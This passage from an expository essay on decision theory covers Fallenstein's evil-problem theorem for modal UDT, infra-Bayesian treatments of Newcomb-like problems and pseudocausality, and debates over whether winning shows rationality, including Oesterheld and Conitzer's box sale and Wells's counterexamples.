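A problem is *provably* extensional if provability logic proves this formula. The condition formalizes "decision-determined" and makes one sense of "fair" precise. The Newcomb program satisfies it because the program responds only to what the agent returns, but the Alphabetical Box violates it.

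In an extensional problem, every act has a single outcome that is the same for everybody. This class looks very easy, so you might expect some theory to do best on every problem in it.

### A losing problem for every theory

FDT agents earn $1,000 less than CDT agents in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who always runs FDT. The LessWrong user drnickbone discussed similar games in *Problematic Problems for TDT*. The post points out that if the predictor reveals which program it simulated, each version of timeless decision theory has a matching problem on which it loses to other agents.

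One variant works against any theory, even if its agents can randomize. A predictor simulates an agent that uses the theory to find how likely it is to take each of ten numbered boxes. The predictor puts a prize in the least likely box, or the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be above 10%, so an agent that uses the theory has at most a 10% chance of winning. Anyone who can work out the simulated agent's probabilities can win every time.

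Fallenstein turned the idea into a theorem about provability logic. For any theory T, the "evil" problem gives the best outcome to agents that act differently from T and the second-best outcome to agents that act the same way. With two acts, it looks like this:

| | T picks Left | T picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks Left | second-best | best |
| Agent picks Right | best | second-best |

What T picks is a mathematical fact, so only one of these columns is real, and each act has a fixed outcome.

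The description seems circular, because the problem depends on what T does when it faces that same problem. The construction avoids this in three steps:

1. Write a game F(a, b) that has the best outcome if a and b differ and the second-best if they match.
2. Find an act B such that T returns B when it reasons about the game F(B, B). The theorem about self-referring formulas guarantees that there is exactly one.
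3. Keep B in the second slot and leave the first slot open. The evil problem is P(a) = F(a, B).

On this problem, T returns B and gets the second-best outcome. The problem refers to the actual agent's act directly, never inside a box, so it is provably extensional. If T picks Left, a program that always picks Right beats it. So no theory that we can write in this logic is optimal on every provably extensional problem.

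This is consistent with the earlier argument that CDT does as well as any algorithm on action-determined problems, because that argument assumes the agent knows how the mechanism responds to each act. Here, the agent knows the mechanism's source code but can't always work out what it implies.

Modal UDT shows how this happens. On its own evil problem, it can prove that it will get the second-best outcome, because its action must match modal UDT's. A proof that Right leads to the best outcome would therefore also prove that it doesn't pick Right. If it found this proof, it would pick Right, making that conclusion false, so a sound system contains no such proof. The same is true of Left. The search then moves on to the second-best outcome, finds a proof that Left leads to it, and stops. Right would have been better, but the agent could prove this only if it could prove that it would pick Left,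 which it can't do in arithmetic.

### Does the winner just think for longer?

A commenter on Fallenstein's argument objected that the contest is unequal. To win, a rival has to work out what T does and then do something else, so it has to compute for longer than T. An agent with eleven years to think can, unsurprisingly, beat one with ten. On this view, the rival wins because it knows something the UDT agent doesn't, not because it is wiser. If someone told the UDT agent what the rival chose, it could make the same choice and do just as well.

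This is a good diagnosis of the two-act case, although a rival that always picks Right computes nothing. It wins by luck and loses on the problem where T picks Right.

Suppose that in the ten-box problem, the predictor gives the simulated agent the same hint as the real one. The hint can then be true only if the agent is unlikely to follow it. An agent that always follows the hint would be most likely to choose the named box, so the prize would be in another box and the hint would be false.

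drnickbone also asked whether there is any sense in which these problems are unfair but Newcomb's problem is fair. Extensionality can't be the answer, because both kinds of problem have it.

### A true axiom that fixes each problem

The agent fails on the evil problem because of something it can't prove, so a natural remedy is to let it prove more. Fallenstein showed that for every provably extensional problem there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT is optimal on that problem if it searches for proofs from arithmetic plus φ. Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran had already proved a version for agents that consider only proofs up to a certain length.

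Let f(i) be the outcome of act i. Each act has exactly one outcome because the problem is extensional. The simplest choice of φ is the complete list of which outcome each act leads to: act 1 leads to f(1), act 2 leads to f(2), and so on. Let j* be the best outcome on the list and i* the first act that leads to it. The proof then has to establish two things.

- *The search gets no further than j\* and i\*.* With φ as an axiom, the agent can prove that if it takes i*, it gets j*.
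- *It doesn't stop earlier by mistake.* Suppose that it found a proof that some act i leads to some outcome j, earlier in the search. It would take i. Since its axioms are true, it would really get j. But no act leads to anything better than j*, and no act before i* leads to j* itself.

The agent therefore takes i* and gets the best outcome any agent can get on this problem. The second step matters because an "if" statement is trivially true when its first part is false. An agent might prove that taking an act would lead to a fortune by proving that it won't take the act. Modal UDT avoids this because it immediately takes any act for which it finds such a proof.

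The result may look like cheating, since φ gives the agent the answers. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version that compares the agent with a rival theory. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if modal UDT's axioms let it prove what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets. Suppose the rival takes act i and gets outcome j. By extensionality, any agent that takes i gets j, so modal UDT can prove that it would get j by taking i. It therefore stops at an outcome at least as good as j. This theorem answers the complaint about unequal thinking time, because it compares modal UDT with a rival only when modal UDT can work out what the rival does.

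Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that no answer sheet is needed. The axioms can come from a single series:

- ¬□⊥: arithmetic is consistent.
- ¬□□⊥: arithmetic doesn't prove that it is inconsistent.
- ¬□□□⊥, and so on, with one more box each time.

Every sentence of provability logic without propositional variables can be proved or refuted from an axiom far enough along this series. Facts about what each act leads to are sentences of this kind, so for any provably extensional problem, modal UDT is optimal if given a strong enough consistency axiom.

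We can try this on the evil problem for plain modal UDT, with Left and Right as the acts. The axiom ¬□⊥ is too weak. With ¬□□⊥, an agent can prove that plain modal UDT picks Left, so the agent picks Right and gets the best outcome. But this stronger agent has its own evil problem, on which a still stronger one would beat it. Each problem has a strong enough axiom in the series, but no single axiom in the series is strong enough for all of them.

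This changes the answer to the last of Yudkowsky's four questions. The class is solved by a sequence of algorithms, each with more powerful axioms than the one before. An agent has to know how far along the sequence to go for the problem it faces.

### Predictors who use proofs

The optimality theorems cover predictors that run the agent. A predictor could instead reason about the agent's source code without running it, but problems with such a predictor are outside the class.

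Suppose one program always picks Left, and another picks Left if arithmetic is consistent and Right if it isn't. Arithmetic is consistent, so both pick Left. But arithmetic can prove this only about the first program, because proving it about the second would mean proving its own consistency. A predictor that rewards programs for *provably* picking Left will therefore reward only the first, although both pick Left.

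Now consider two problems:

- *Provably Left*: you get the good outcome if it is provable that you pick Left.
- *Provably Right*: you get the good outcome if it is provable that you pick Right.

A program that always picks Left wins the first problem, and one that always picks Right wins the second, but no theory we can write in provability logic wins both.

To see why, suppose that arithmetic is inconsistent. Then it proves everything, so every statement that begins with a box is true. A decision theory's formulas mention the problem only inside boxes, so the theory would make the same choice in both problems. This argument can be formalized in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves that if it is inconsistent, the theory makes the same choice in both problems.

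If the theory won both problems, arithmetic would also prove that the theory picks Left in one and Right in the other. Arithmetic would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do. Since arithmetic is consistent, the theory fails to win at least one of the problems.

This matters for Newcomb's problem because a predictor doesn't have to simulate you. Defenders of FDT argue that someone who accurately reasons about your algorithm is in effect running it. But for agents that choose by searching for proofs, simulating the agent and reasoning about its algorithm aren't always equivalent. The theorems also don't cover the games that Barasz and colleagues studied, in which each player tries to prove what the other will do.

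### Learning which problem you face

A modal agent has the source code of its universe, whereas most agents have to learn what sort of world they are in. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning for agents that can't describe their world completely. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one reason they can't is that the world contains the agent, which is too big to fit into its own hypotheses. Kosoy also said that the theory basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar paradoxes. Later work identified a condition under which this is true.

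An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, none of them treated as more likely to be right than the others. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces one standard form, the *credal set*, to the philosopher Isaac Levi. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result across the distributions in the set.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows how this works when a perfect predictor is involved. The agent's hypothesis includes every policy that the predictor might have forecast, and the agent assumes the worst about which one it was. But if the agent does something that contradicts the forecast policy, that branch of the hypothesis is impossible, and its probability disappears. Results are losses from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), so a branch that disappears contributes a loss of 0. In Newcomb's problem,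 the losses are:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0 | impossible, so 0 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | impossible, so 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box, but it doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act. In *XOR blackmail*, there is a 1% chance that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether there are termites sends you a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't.

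An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is a sign that the house is fine. People who would pay get the letter whenever there are no termites, so their average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. People who would refuse lose an average of $10,000, all from termites. The infra-Bayesian calculation counts $1,000,000 as a loss of 1 and $1,000 as a loss of 0.001. The worst-case loss is then 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the agent refuses, as a CDT agent would.

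### An agent that runs

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this kind. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent one holds $1. If the agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor with accuracy a forecasts one-boxing with probability

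q = p × (2a − 1) + (1 − a)

and the agent's average reward is 10q + (1 − p). Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore adds 10 × (2a − 1) and costs 1, so one-boxing is better if a is above 0.55. The agent switched at that point and earned the best possible average on either side of it. It already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, though, so this experiment tested how it chooses and not how it learns.

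Another experiment shows the drawback of assuming the worst. The infra-Bayesian agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid out more often. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had some chance of losing the agent 1,000. Aryal and colleagues compared the agent with an ordinary Bayesian one by *regret*, which is how much worse an agent does than the best policy. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agent started out thinking that only 1% were, its median regret was 610, against 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew this, its median regret was 0.4, against 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

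### Pseudocausality

The infra-Bayesian method fails on the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor is now perfect, but the best policy is still to leave the $1,000 behind only when the million is there.

Suppose the agent adopts this policy and considers the hypothesis that the predictor forecast "always take the $1,000". Under this hypothesis, the other box is empty, so the agent takes the $1,000, just as the forecast policy would. Nothing contradicts the forecast, so the agent can't rule out the hypothesis and expects $1,000 in the worst case. It would expect the same if it always took the $1,000, so it has no reason to prefer the better policy. The two policies differ only in what they do on seeing a million, which never happens under this forecast.

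*Pseudocausality* is the condition that rules this out. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy π is also optimal if it agrees with π* in every situation that has nonzero probability under π. The transparent problem isn't pseudocausal, because "always take the $1,000" is worse than π* but differs from it only in situations that have probability zero when the agent always takes the $1,000.

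*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* proves that the condition is enough if an agent faces the same problem repeatedly. As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, the best loss in its model approaches the best loss in the real problem, and policies that are optimal in the model become optimal in the real problem.

In the proof, an agent follows π* in every round. By pseudocausality, any forecast that would make this agent do worse than the optimum must conflict with π* in some situation that has a positive probability. A hypothesis therefore loses at least a fixed fraction of its probability each time it includes such a forecast. After many of these rounds it has almost no probability left, so it contributes almost nothing to the expected loss.

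The transparent problem meets the condition if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she puts in the million 1% of the time even for people who would take everything. An agent that leaves the $1,000 whenever it sees the million then has a 1% chance per round of contradicting the forecast "always take the $1,000". After 500 rounds, that forecast has less than 1% of its original probability. With enough rounds, leaving the $1,000 becomes the best policy in the model too.

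| Problem | Best policy | CDT | EDT | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take one box | no | yes | yes |
| XOR blackmail | refuse to pay | yes | no | yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | no | no | yes |
| Transparent boxes, forecast of what you do if the box is empty | leave the $1,000 only if the other box is empty | no | undefined | yes |
| Transparent boxes, forecast of what you do if the box is full | leave the $1,000 if the other box is full | no | undefined | no |
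| The same, with occasional mistakes | leave the $1,000 if the other box is full | no | no | yes, after enough rounds |

The last three columns show whether each theory recommends the best policy. EDT is undefined where it would have to condition on an event with probability zero. Every problem except the fifth is pseudocausal.

Kosoy has since reformulated the decision theory in more general terms. In this version, "pseudocausal" has a stricter meaning that doesn't depend on the payoffs, and the condition described above is called "stable". The new theory agrees with CDT, EDT and FDT on a class of ordinary causal problems, as the four-question method requires. But adding the same constant to every loss can change which policy it recommends, because impossible branches count as a loss of zero. Kosoy acknowledges this odd feature.

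The theorem describes what a successful learner would end up doing, but it doesn't provide a practical algorithm. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* are about algorithms. In the 2026 paper's setting, the learner has to discover the right set of distributions, but it only has to match that set's worst-case guarantees.

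### Acting on impossible observations

One critic thinks infra-Bayesianism favors one-boxing in Newcomb's problem only because its designers arranged for inconsistent branches not to count. The critic takes its failure with transparent boxes as a sign that it hasn't explained how to reason about acts you won't perform. Kosoy replies that the achievement is in learning. Ordinary reinforcement learners can fail to reach the best reward when they repeatedly play games like these, but an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the game is pseudocausal.

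Kosoy also argues that a problem should count as fair only if it is pseudocausal. To do well in the excluded case, an agent has to stick to its plan after seeing something that is impossible under its hypothesis. But a learner that sees such a thing should discard the hypothesis and rely on its others. The critic expects learning agents to do well in this case anyway, while Kosoy suspects that this can be proved impossible.

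That may depend on the framework. Kosoy later pointed out that agents in a related theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, would leave the $1,000 in a repeated version of the transparent problem. But they can differ from updateless agents in other problems. Suppose you press one of two buttons and then play Newcomb's problem, and the predictor fills the box only if you would take one box whichever button you had pressed. An updateless agent takes one box, but a physicalist agent might take both, because it doesn't count the version that pressed the other button as itself and so has no settled view of what that version would do.

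## Whether winning on a class of problems shows a theory is rational

The dispute over pseudocausal problems is about which problems a theory can do badly on without being at fault. Yudkowsky's method also depends on the answer, because it counts a theory as broken if its followers predictably do worse than other people on a fair class of problems. Causal decision theorists can resist this by denying that doing worse is a sign of bad advice, or by denying that the problems are fair.

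### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In *Riches and Rationality*, Erica takes one box in Newcomb's problem and Chloe takes both. Chloe points out that Erica would have $1,000 more if she had taken both, whatever the predictor forecast. Erica agrees but still thinks she chose well. If Chloe is so smart, she asks, "why ain'cha rich?"

A quick version of Erica's argument is that one-boxing has the higher expected return, and it is rational to maximize expected return. Wells objects in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that this assumes EDT, because "expected return" here is just the value EDT assigns to an act. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT leave with far more money on average than people who follow CDT, and the proposed explanation is that EDT gives them better advice.

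Luck can't explain the gap, since the gap persists however often they play, and both groups can foresee it. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, strengthens the argument by comparing people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. If one person's way of deciding tends to get better results, that person seems more rational. Weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all stop people from getting what they want, and Greene finds it odd to think of rationality as another obstacle.

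### Riches for the irrational

Gibbard and Harper replied that the predictor rewards irrationality. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, agrees, and adds that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million dollars, because there was no million to take when they chose. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the choice doesn't cause the reward.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds to the decision she forecasts, regardless of how the agent reaches it. Greene adds that a predictor who looked for irrationality itself would create a very different problem. The two-boxer can still say that the predictor rewards one particular act, which happens to be irrational. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which one-boxers deny.

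Lewis wondered whether one-boxers should at least admit that a predictor *could* reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor who leaves the million only if she forecasts the choice that EDT calls irrational. Let x be the probability of the million given that you take one box, and y its probability given that you take both. EDT favors one-boxing if x is greater than y + 0.001. There are three cases:

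- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, the predictor rewards it, so x is near 1 and y is near 0. But then EDT favors one-boxing.
- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, x is near 0 and y is near 1. But then EDT favors two-boxing.
- If the choices are tied, she never leaves the million, so x and y are both near 0. But then two-boxing is better by $1,000, and there is no tie.

The problem is impossible because, under EDT, confidently expecting a large reward for an act is enough to make the act rational. An EDT agent can therefore never be in the two-boxer's position of knowing, as she chooses, that only the irrational choice will make people rich. This means one-boxers can reject Gibbard and Harper's moral and two-boxers can accept it without either side being inconsistent. Lewis reluctantly called this a standoff.

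### Rachel and Irene

Joyce's 1999 book on causal decision theory retells Newcomb's problem with a bank account. On Monday, a psychologist who is good at predicting people offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in your account if he predicted that you would refuse. Rachel accepts the $1,000. Irene refuses it, finds that she is a millionaire, and asks Rachel why she isn't rich.

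Rachel answers that she isn't the type the psychologist expects to refuse the $1,000. She knew this, so she had good reason to think $1,000 was the most she could get, and she took it. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks Rachel can say yes. She would be wishing for Irene's *options*, which include keeping a million dollars, without endorsing Irene's *choice*. If Rachel had Irene's bank balance, she would still take the $1,000.

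*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* replies that you can reasonably envy someone's genes if a predictor rewards genes, but a rational agent should never envy someone merely for her choices. Irene has better options only because of how she chooses. Rachel would have had them too if she had been disposed to refuse, whatever her reasoning.

Rachel can accept all this and point out that nothing she does on Monday will change Friday's deposit. Her wish to be a different type violates reflective consistency, but Joyce doesn't accept reflective consistency as a test of whether she chose well. The two sides agree that Irene's disposition caused her riches and that her refusal on Monday didn't, but they disagree about whether to judge the refusal by its own effects or by those of the disposition.

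### Blue eyes

Wells turns Rachel's answer into a general objection, using a game called *Bluecomb*. It has the usual two boxes, but an observer fills the opaque one if she judges that you have blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and usually makes $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and usually makes $1,000. Green is doing as well as she can, while Blue loses $1,000 a month by leaving the second box.

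If most blue-eyed people take one box and most other people take both, a theory that recommends one-boxing in Bluecomb will have much richer followers than one that recommends two-boxing. But eye color explains the gap, and the advice to one-box is still terrible. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans your brain for a property E, which most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. E would then explain why one-boxers are rich, just as eye color does in Bluecomb.

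One way to compare the games is to ask what happens if the poorer player changes her policy. If Green starts taking one box, she will usually get nothing, because she still has green eyes. If a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem becomes a committed one-boxer, and the predictor stays accurate, later scans will find E and she will make $1,000,000 a month. But if changing her policy doesn't affect E, just as it doesn't affect eye color, the game is like Newcomb's Soda, and Gloria takes both boxes.

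Wells can answer that changing her ways before the next scan won't help with the boxes in front of her now. Their contents are part of her circumstances, and we don't blame people for bad luck. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that philosophers can't use this defence, that two-boxers were poor for lack of opportunity, if they accept the usual claim about Frankfurt cases. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts on his own, but a hidden device would have made him do the same thing if he had been about to do otherwise. The usual claim is that he had no opportunity to act differently.

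### A fair game that EDT may lose

Lewis had looked for a case in which two-boxers could ask one-boxers why *they* weren't rich, but didn't find one. Wells offers *Newcomb Coin Toss*. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill that you will have to pay. You can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. A predictor has forecast which you will do, and has set a light accordingly:

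| | Forecast: take it for free | Forecast: buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | on | on or off at random |
| Bill in the box | on or off at random | off |

You may look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Buying the box looks absurd, since you could have the same box for nothing. But once an EDT agent has seen the light, her choice is evidence about what is in the box. For example, if the light is on and she buys, the predictor forecast that she would buy, and this combination happens only when the box holds the check. For a perfect predictor, EDT's values are:

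| | Take it for free | Buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| Light off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |

So she will buy the box whatever she sees. Before looking, she gives the check an even chance whether she takes the box for free or buys it, so she values taking it for free at $1,000 and buying it at −$2,000. She therefore pays $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, still takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

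Both agents end up with the same box, but one has paid $2,000 to stop herself from making a worse choice. The coin gave them the same chance of a check, so Wells thinks unequal opportunities can't explain the gap between them.

*Equal opportunities in Newcomb's problem and elsewhere* replies that Wells hasn't described a problem in which this happens. It finds four problems the example could be describing and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each.

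Even if Wells is right, the case doesn't count against every theory that recommends one-boxing. An updateless agent would see that the best policy is to look for free and never buy, so she would do as well as the CDT agent. *EDT and the Ostrich* makes a similar distinction. It presents another case against EDT, but holds that functional decision theory and Meacham's cohesive theory, whatever their other faults, don't share EDT's problem of managing the news.

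### Two boxes for sale

A CDT agent does poorly in Newcomb's problem but doesn't lose money. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a sale in which such an agent does lose money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

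Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted Box 1, Box 2 and no purchase. Box 1 is full unless she predicted that he would buy it, so the chances are:

- Box 1 is full: p₀ + p₂
- Box 2 is full: p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two chances add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one must be 50% or more. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 and declining is worth nothing, so a CDT agent buys.

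But the box he buys is full only if the seller made a mistake, so his average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Once he has paid, he agrees with this calculation and regrets his purchase. An EDT agent declines and loses nothing.

In a second version, the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and holds the sale on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays, although he could have refused both offers and kept his money. An EDT agent who knew they would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday.

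The two-boxer's usual defence in Newcomb's problem is that she did as well as possible with the boxes in front of her. The buyer can't use this defence, because with the same boxes he would have done better, on average, by declining. Someone who declines can't use it either, because there is at least a 75% chance that the seller foresaw this and filled both boxes, so buying either one would have been worth at least $1.25 on average. If we hold the contents fixed, as causal decision theorists do, then whatever someone chooses, another option would have been better on average.

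### Answers to the sale

The sale works with any predictive accuracy above 50% if the seller adjusts the prize, so a causal decision theorist who objects that nobody can predict her well enough would have to deny that anyone can do better than chance. Suppose the seller is right 51% of the time and sets the prize at $2.02. A CDT agent still expects to gain at least a cent, while the seller makes about a cent per sale on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare predicting a buyer to playing rock-paper-scissors, where most people fall into patterns. By 2020, one online program had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

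Tossing a coin would make the buyer harder to predict, but under CDT it is never better than buying the box that looks best. The seller can also empty the boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. A CDT agent then has a reason not to toss, and is predictable again.

Another answer is that the theory was never meant for such cases and so shouldn't be judged by them. This answer is awkward for anyone who supports CDT because of its advice in Newcomb's problem, since that problem resembles the sale.

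The Monday payment is easier to defend. Causal decision theorists already accept that agents may want one thing early and another later. In Newcomb's problem, though, the agent loses her influence over the box in between, when the predictor examines her. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the buyer's view changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one. Some of the best-known arguments for maximizing expected utility also rely on the claim that agents who don't do so would accept a sure loss, so it would be odd to accept those arguments and dismiss this one.

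Some of the repairs to CDT that seemed promising in *Death in Damascus* don't help here. None of the three options is ratifiable. Tournament theory recommends buying because it involves less regret than declining. If you buy Box 1, you should expect to do $0.25 worse than if you had declined, whereas if you decline, you should expect to do at least $1.25 worse than if you had bought Box 1.

An agent using a version of CDT that follows the plan they would have chosen on Monday refuses to pay the $0.20, but still buys a box if there is only one decision. This version also gives strange results in other cases. Suppose you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines you on Friday, and you face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. You take one box because you would have planned to on Thursday, but if you hadn't had the peppermint decision, you would have had no earlier point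 to plan from and would take both boxes.

The most promising change is to let the buyer consider several probability distributions, including one in which Box 1 is probably empty and one in which Box 2 is. If he judges each option by its worst case, he declines to buy either box. Unlike an infra-Bayesian agent, he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better by $1,000 under every distribution. The drawback is that he turns down both boxes while certain that at least one of them is full.

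Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing without defending CDT's rule. They imagine a firefighter who calculates the causal expected value of entering a building by each of three doors, then loses her notes. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 0 and 10, but not which of those two scored 10. She should use the middle door, although she knows it isn't the best by CDT's measure.

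We can treat the sale similarly. In Newcomb's problem, you know which option would actually pay more. In the sale, you know that buying one of the boxes would pay more than declining, but you don't know which one, so this knowledge is little help in choosing. This gives two-boxers a way to refuse the boxes, although Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the sale a devastating counterexample to CDT as it stands.

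### Decision theory as an experiment

Greene proposes testing decision theories much as a pharmacist tests drugs, but with thought experiments. The approach follows Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory treats the sides as equivalent, so players who follow it should choose at random and will match half the time. In practice, most people say "heads" and match much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule players can find is rational, whatever the reasoning behind it.

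To run Greene's experiment, you describe what the agent believes, imagine a world where the chances match those beliefs, and work out the average results. But you also have to decide what the experiment varies:

- If it varies the *act*, you hold the contents of the box fixed, and two-boxing is better by $1,000.
- If it varies the *decision theory*, you start when the agent can still adopt one. The predictor then examines her, and theories that recommend one-boxing do far better.

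Both experiments are causal, so Greene thinks one-boxers and two-boxers needn't disagree about causation, only about what to vary. Neither experiment gives you a reason to give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because neither your act nor your theory affects whether you have the lesion.

This approach doesn't support one-boxing against every predictor. If the predictor made her forecast before you were born, your theory can't have influenced it. Greene says such a case would test whatever produced you, not how you make decisions. Functional decision theory still recommends taking one box if the forecast depends on your computation.

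The timing of the forecast is also a problem for cohesive theory, which evaluates plans by the probabilities you had before any evidence. If you interpret those plans causally, one-boxing helps only if the forecast is still to come. For a nearly perfect predictor, you should therefore take one box only if you initially thought there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that you were living before the forecast. It's hard to see where that probability would come from. Greene concludes that nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory theory of this kind.

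Causal decision theorists will ask why we should vary theories and not acts. Greene's main reason is that rationality shouldn't be a hindrance, but Parfit would say that a good disposition can still produce irrational acts. Schwarz proposes a different test: how well theories do across many decision problems, however those problems arose. If someone is already blackmailing you and will go away for $1, you do better by paying. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail, but that doesn't help her once she is being blackmailed. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on this test than selfish FDT agents.

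### Who decides what is fair?

Greene excludes problems whose rewards depend essentially on which theory the agent uses. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that is no more a fault in CDT than it would be a fault in a flu drug if someone poisoned the patients who took it. Other definitions exclude more:

| A problem is fair if ... | It excludes | Who does best on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| your outcome depends on nothing about you except acts you have performed | Newcomb's problem | CDT agents who know the mechanism |
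| your outcome depends on nothing about you except your decision-type | counterfactual mugging | Gloria |
| your outcome depends on nothing about you except your policy | the Alphabetical Box | updateless agents with the right prior |
| it is pseudocausal | transparent boxes with a perfect predictor who forecasts what you do if the box is full | infra-Bayesian agents, given enough rounds |
| it is provably extensional | the Alphabetical Box | no single theory |

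In the first four rows, the definition seems to determine which theory wins. Schwarz makes this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in it. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often beat FDT. Causal decision theorists will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz thinks FDT does best only on a special reading of "depends", and that nobody has an independent reason to prefer it.

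The last row is an exception. Researchers who favored updateless theories can't have tailored this definition to make their theory win, because that theory loses on its "evil" problem. But a causal decision theorist can still object that the definition counts Newcomb's problem as fair.

We can justify Greene's restriction without assuming any decision theory, because a standard that included problems like the Alphabetical Box would condemn every theory. This argument doesn't exclude Newcomb's problem, where people who use different theories can win the million. To exclude it, a two-boxer has to argue that we should judge agents only by what they can cause, which is close to assuming CDT. But including Newcomb's problem doesn't settle whether one-boxers are rational, because the answer depends on whether we vary the act or the theory.

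Oesterheld and Conitzer's sale suggests a standard that doesn't compare different people's winnings. An agent shouldn't give up money when she could walk away without losing any. A CDT buyer violates this standard when she pays $0.20 to cancel the sale, and an EDT agent does something similar if she pays $2,000 to avoid looking at a light in Wells's case.

But an updateless agent also gives Omega $100 after tails, when refusing would cost her nothing. She will answer that, before the toss, paying was part of a policy worth $4,950. A causal decision theorist will answer that the toss is over. To apply even this simple standard, we have to decide whether to measure the loss from the moment of choice or from some earlier point, and the theories disagree about which to use.

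An engineer designing an agent has a practical reason to measure from the start, since she has to choose its decision rule before it faces any problems. Schwarz agrees that it is sensible for her to ask which rule to choose, but thinks the answer depends on what the agent will encounter and what it cares about. He also denies that her answer would show what it is rational for the agent to do once it is facing the boxes.
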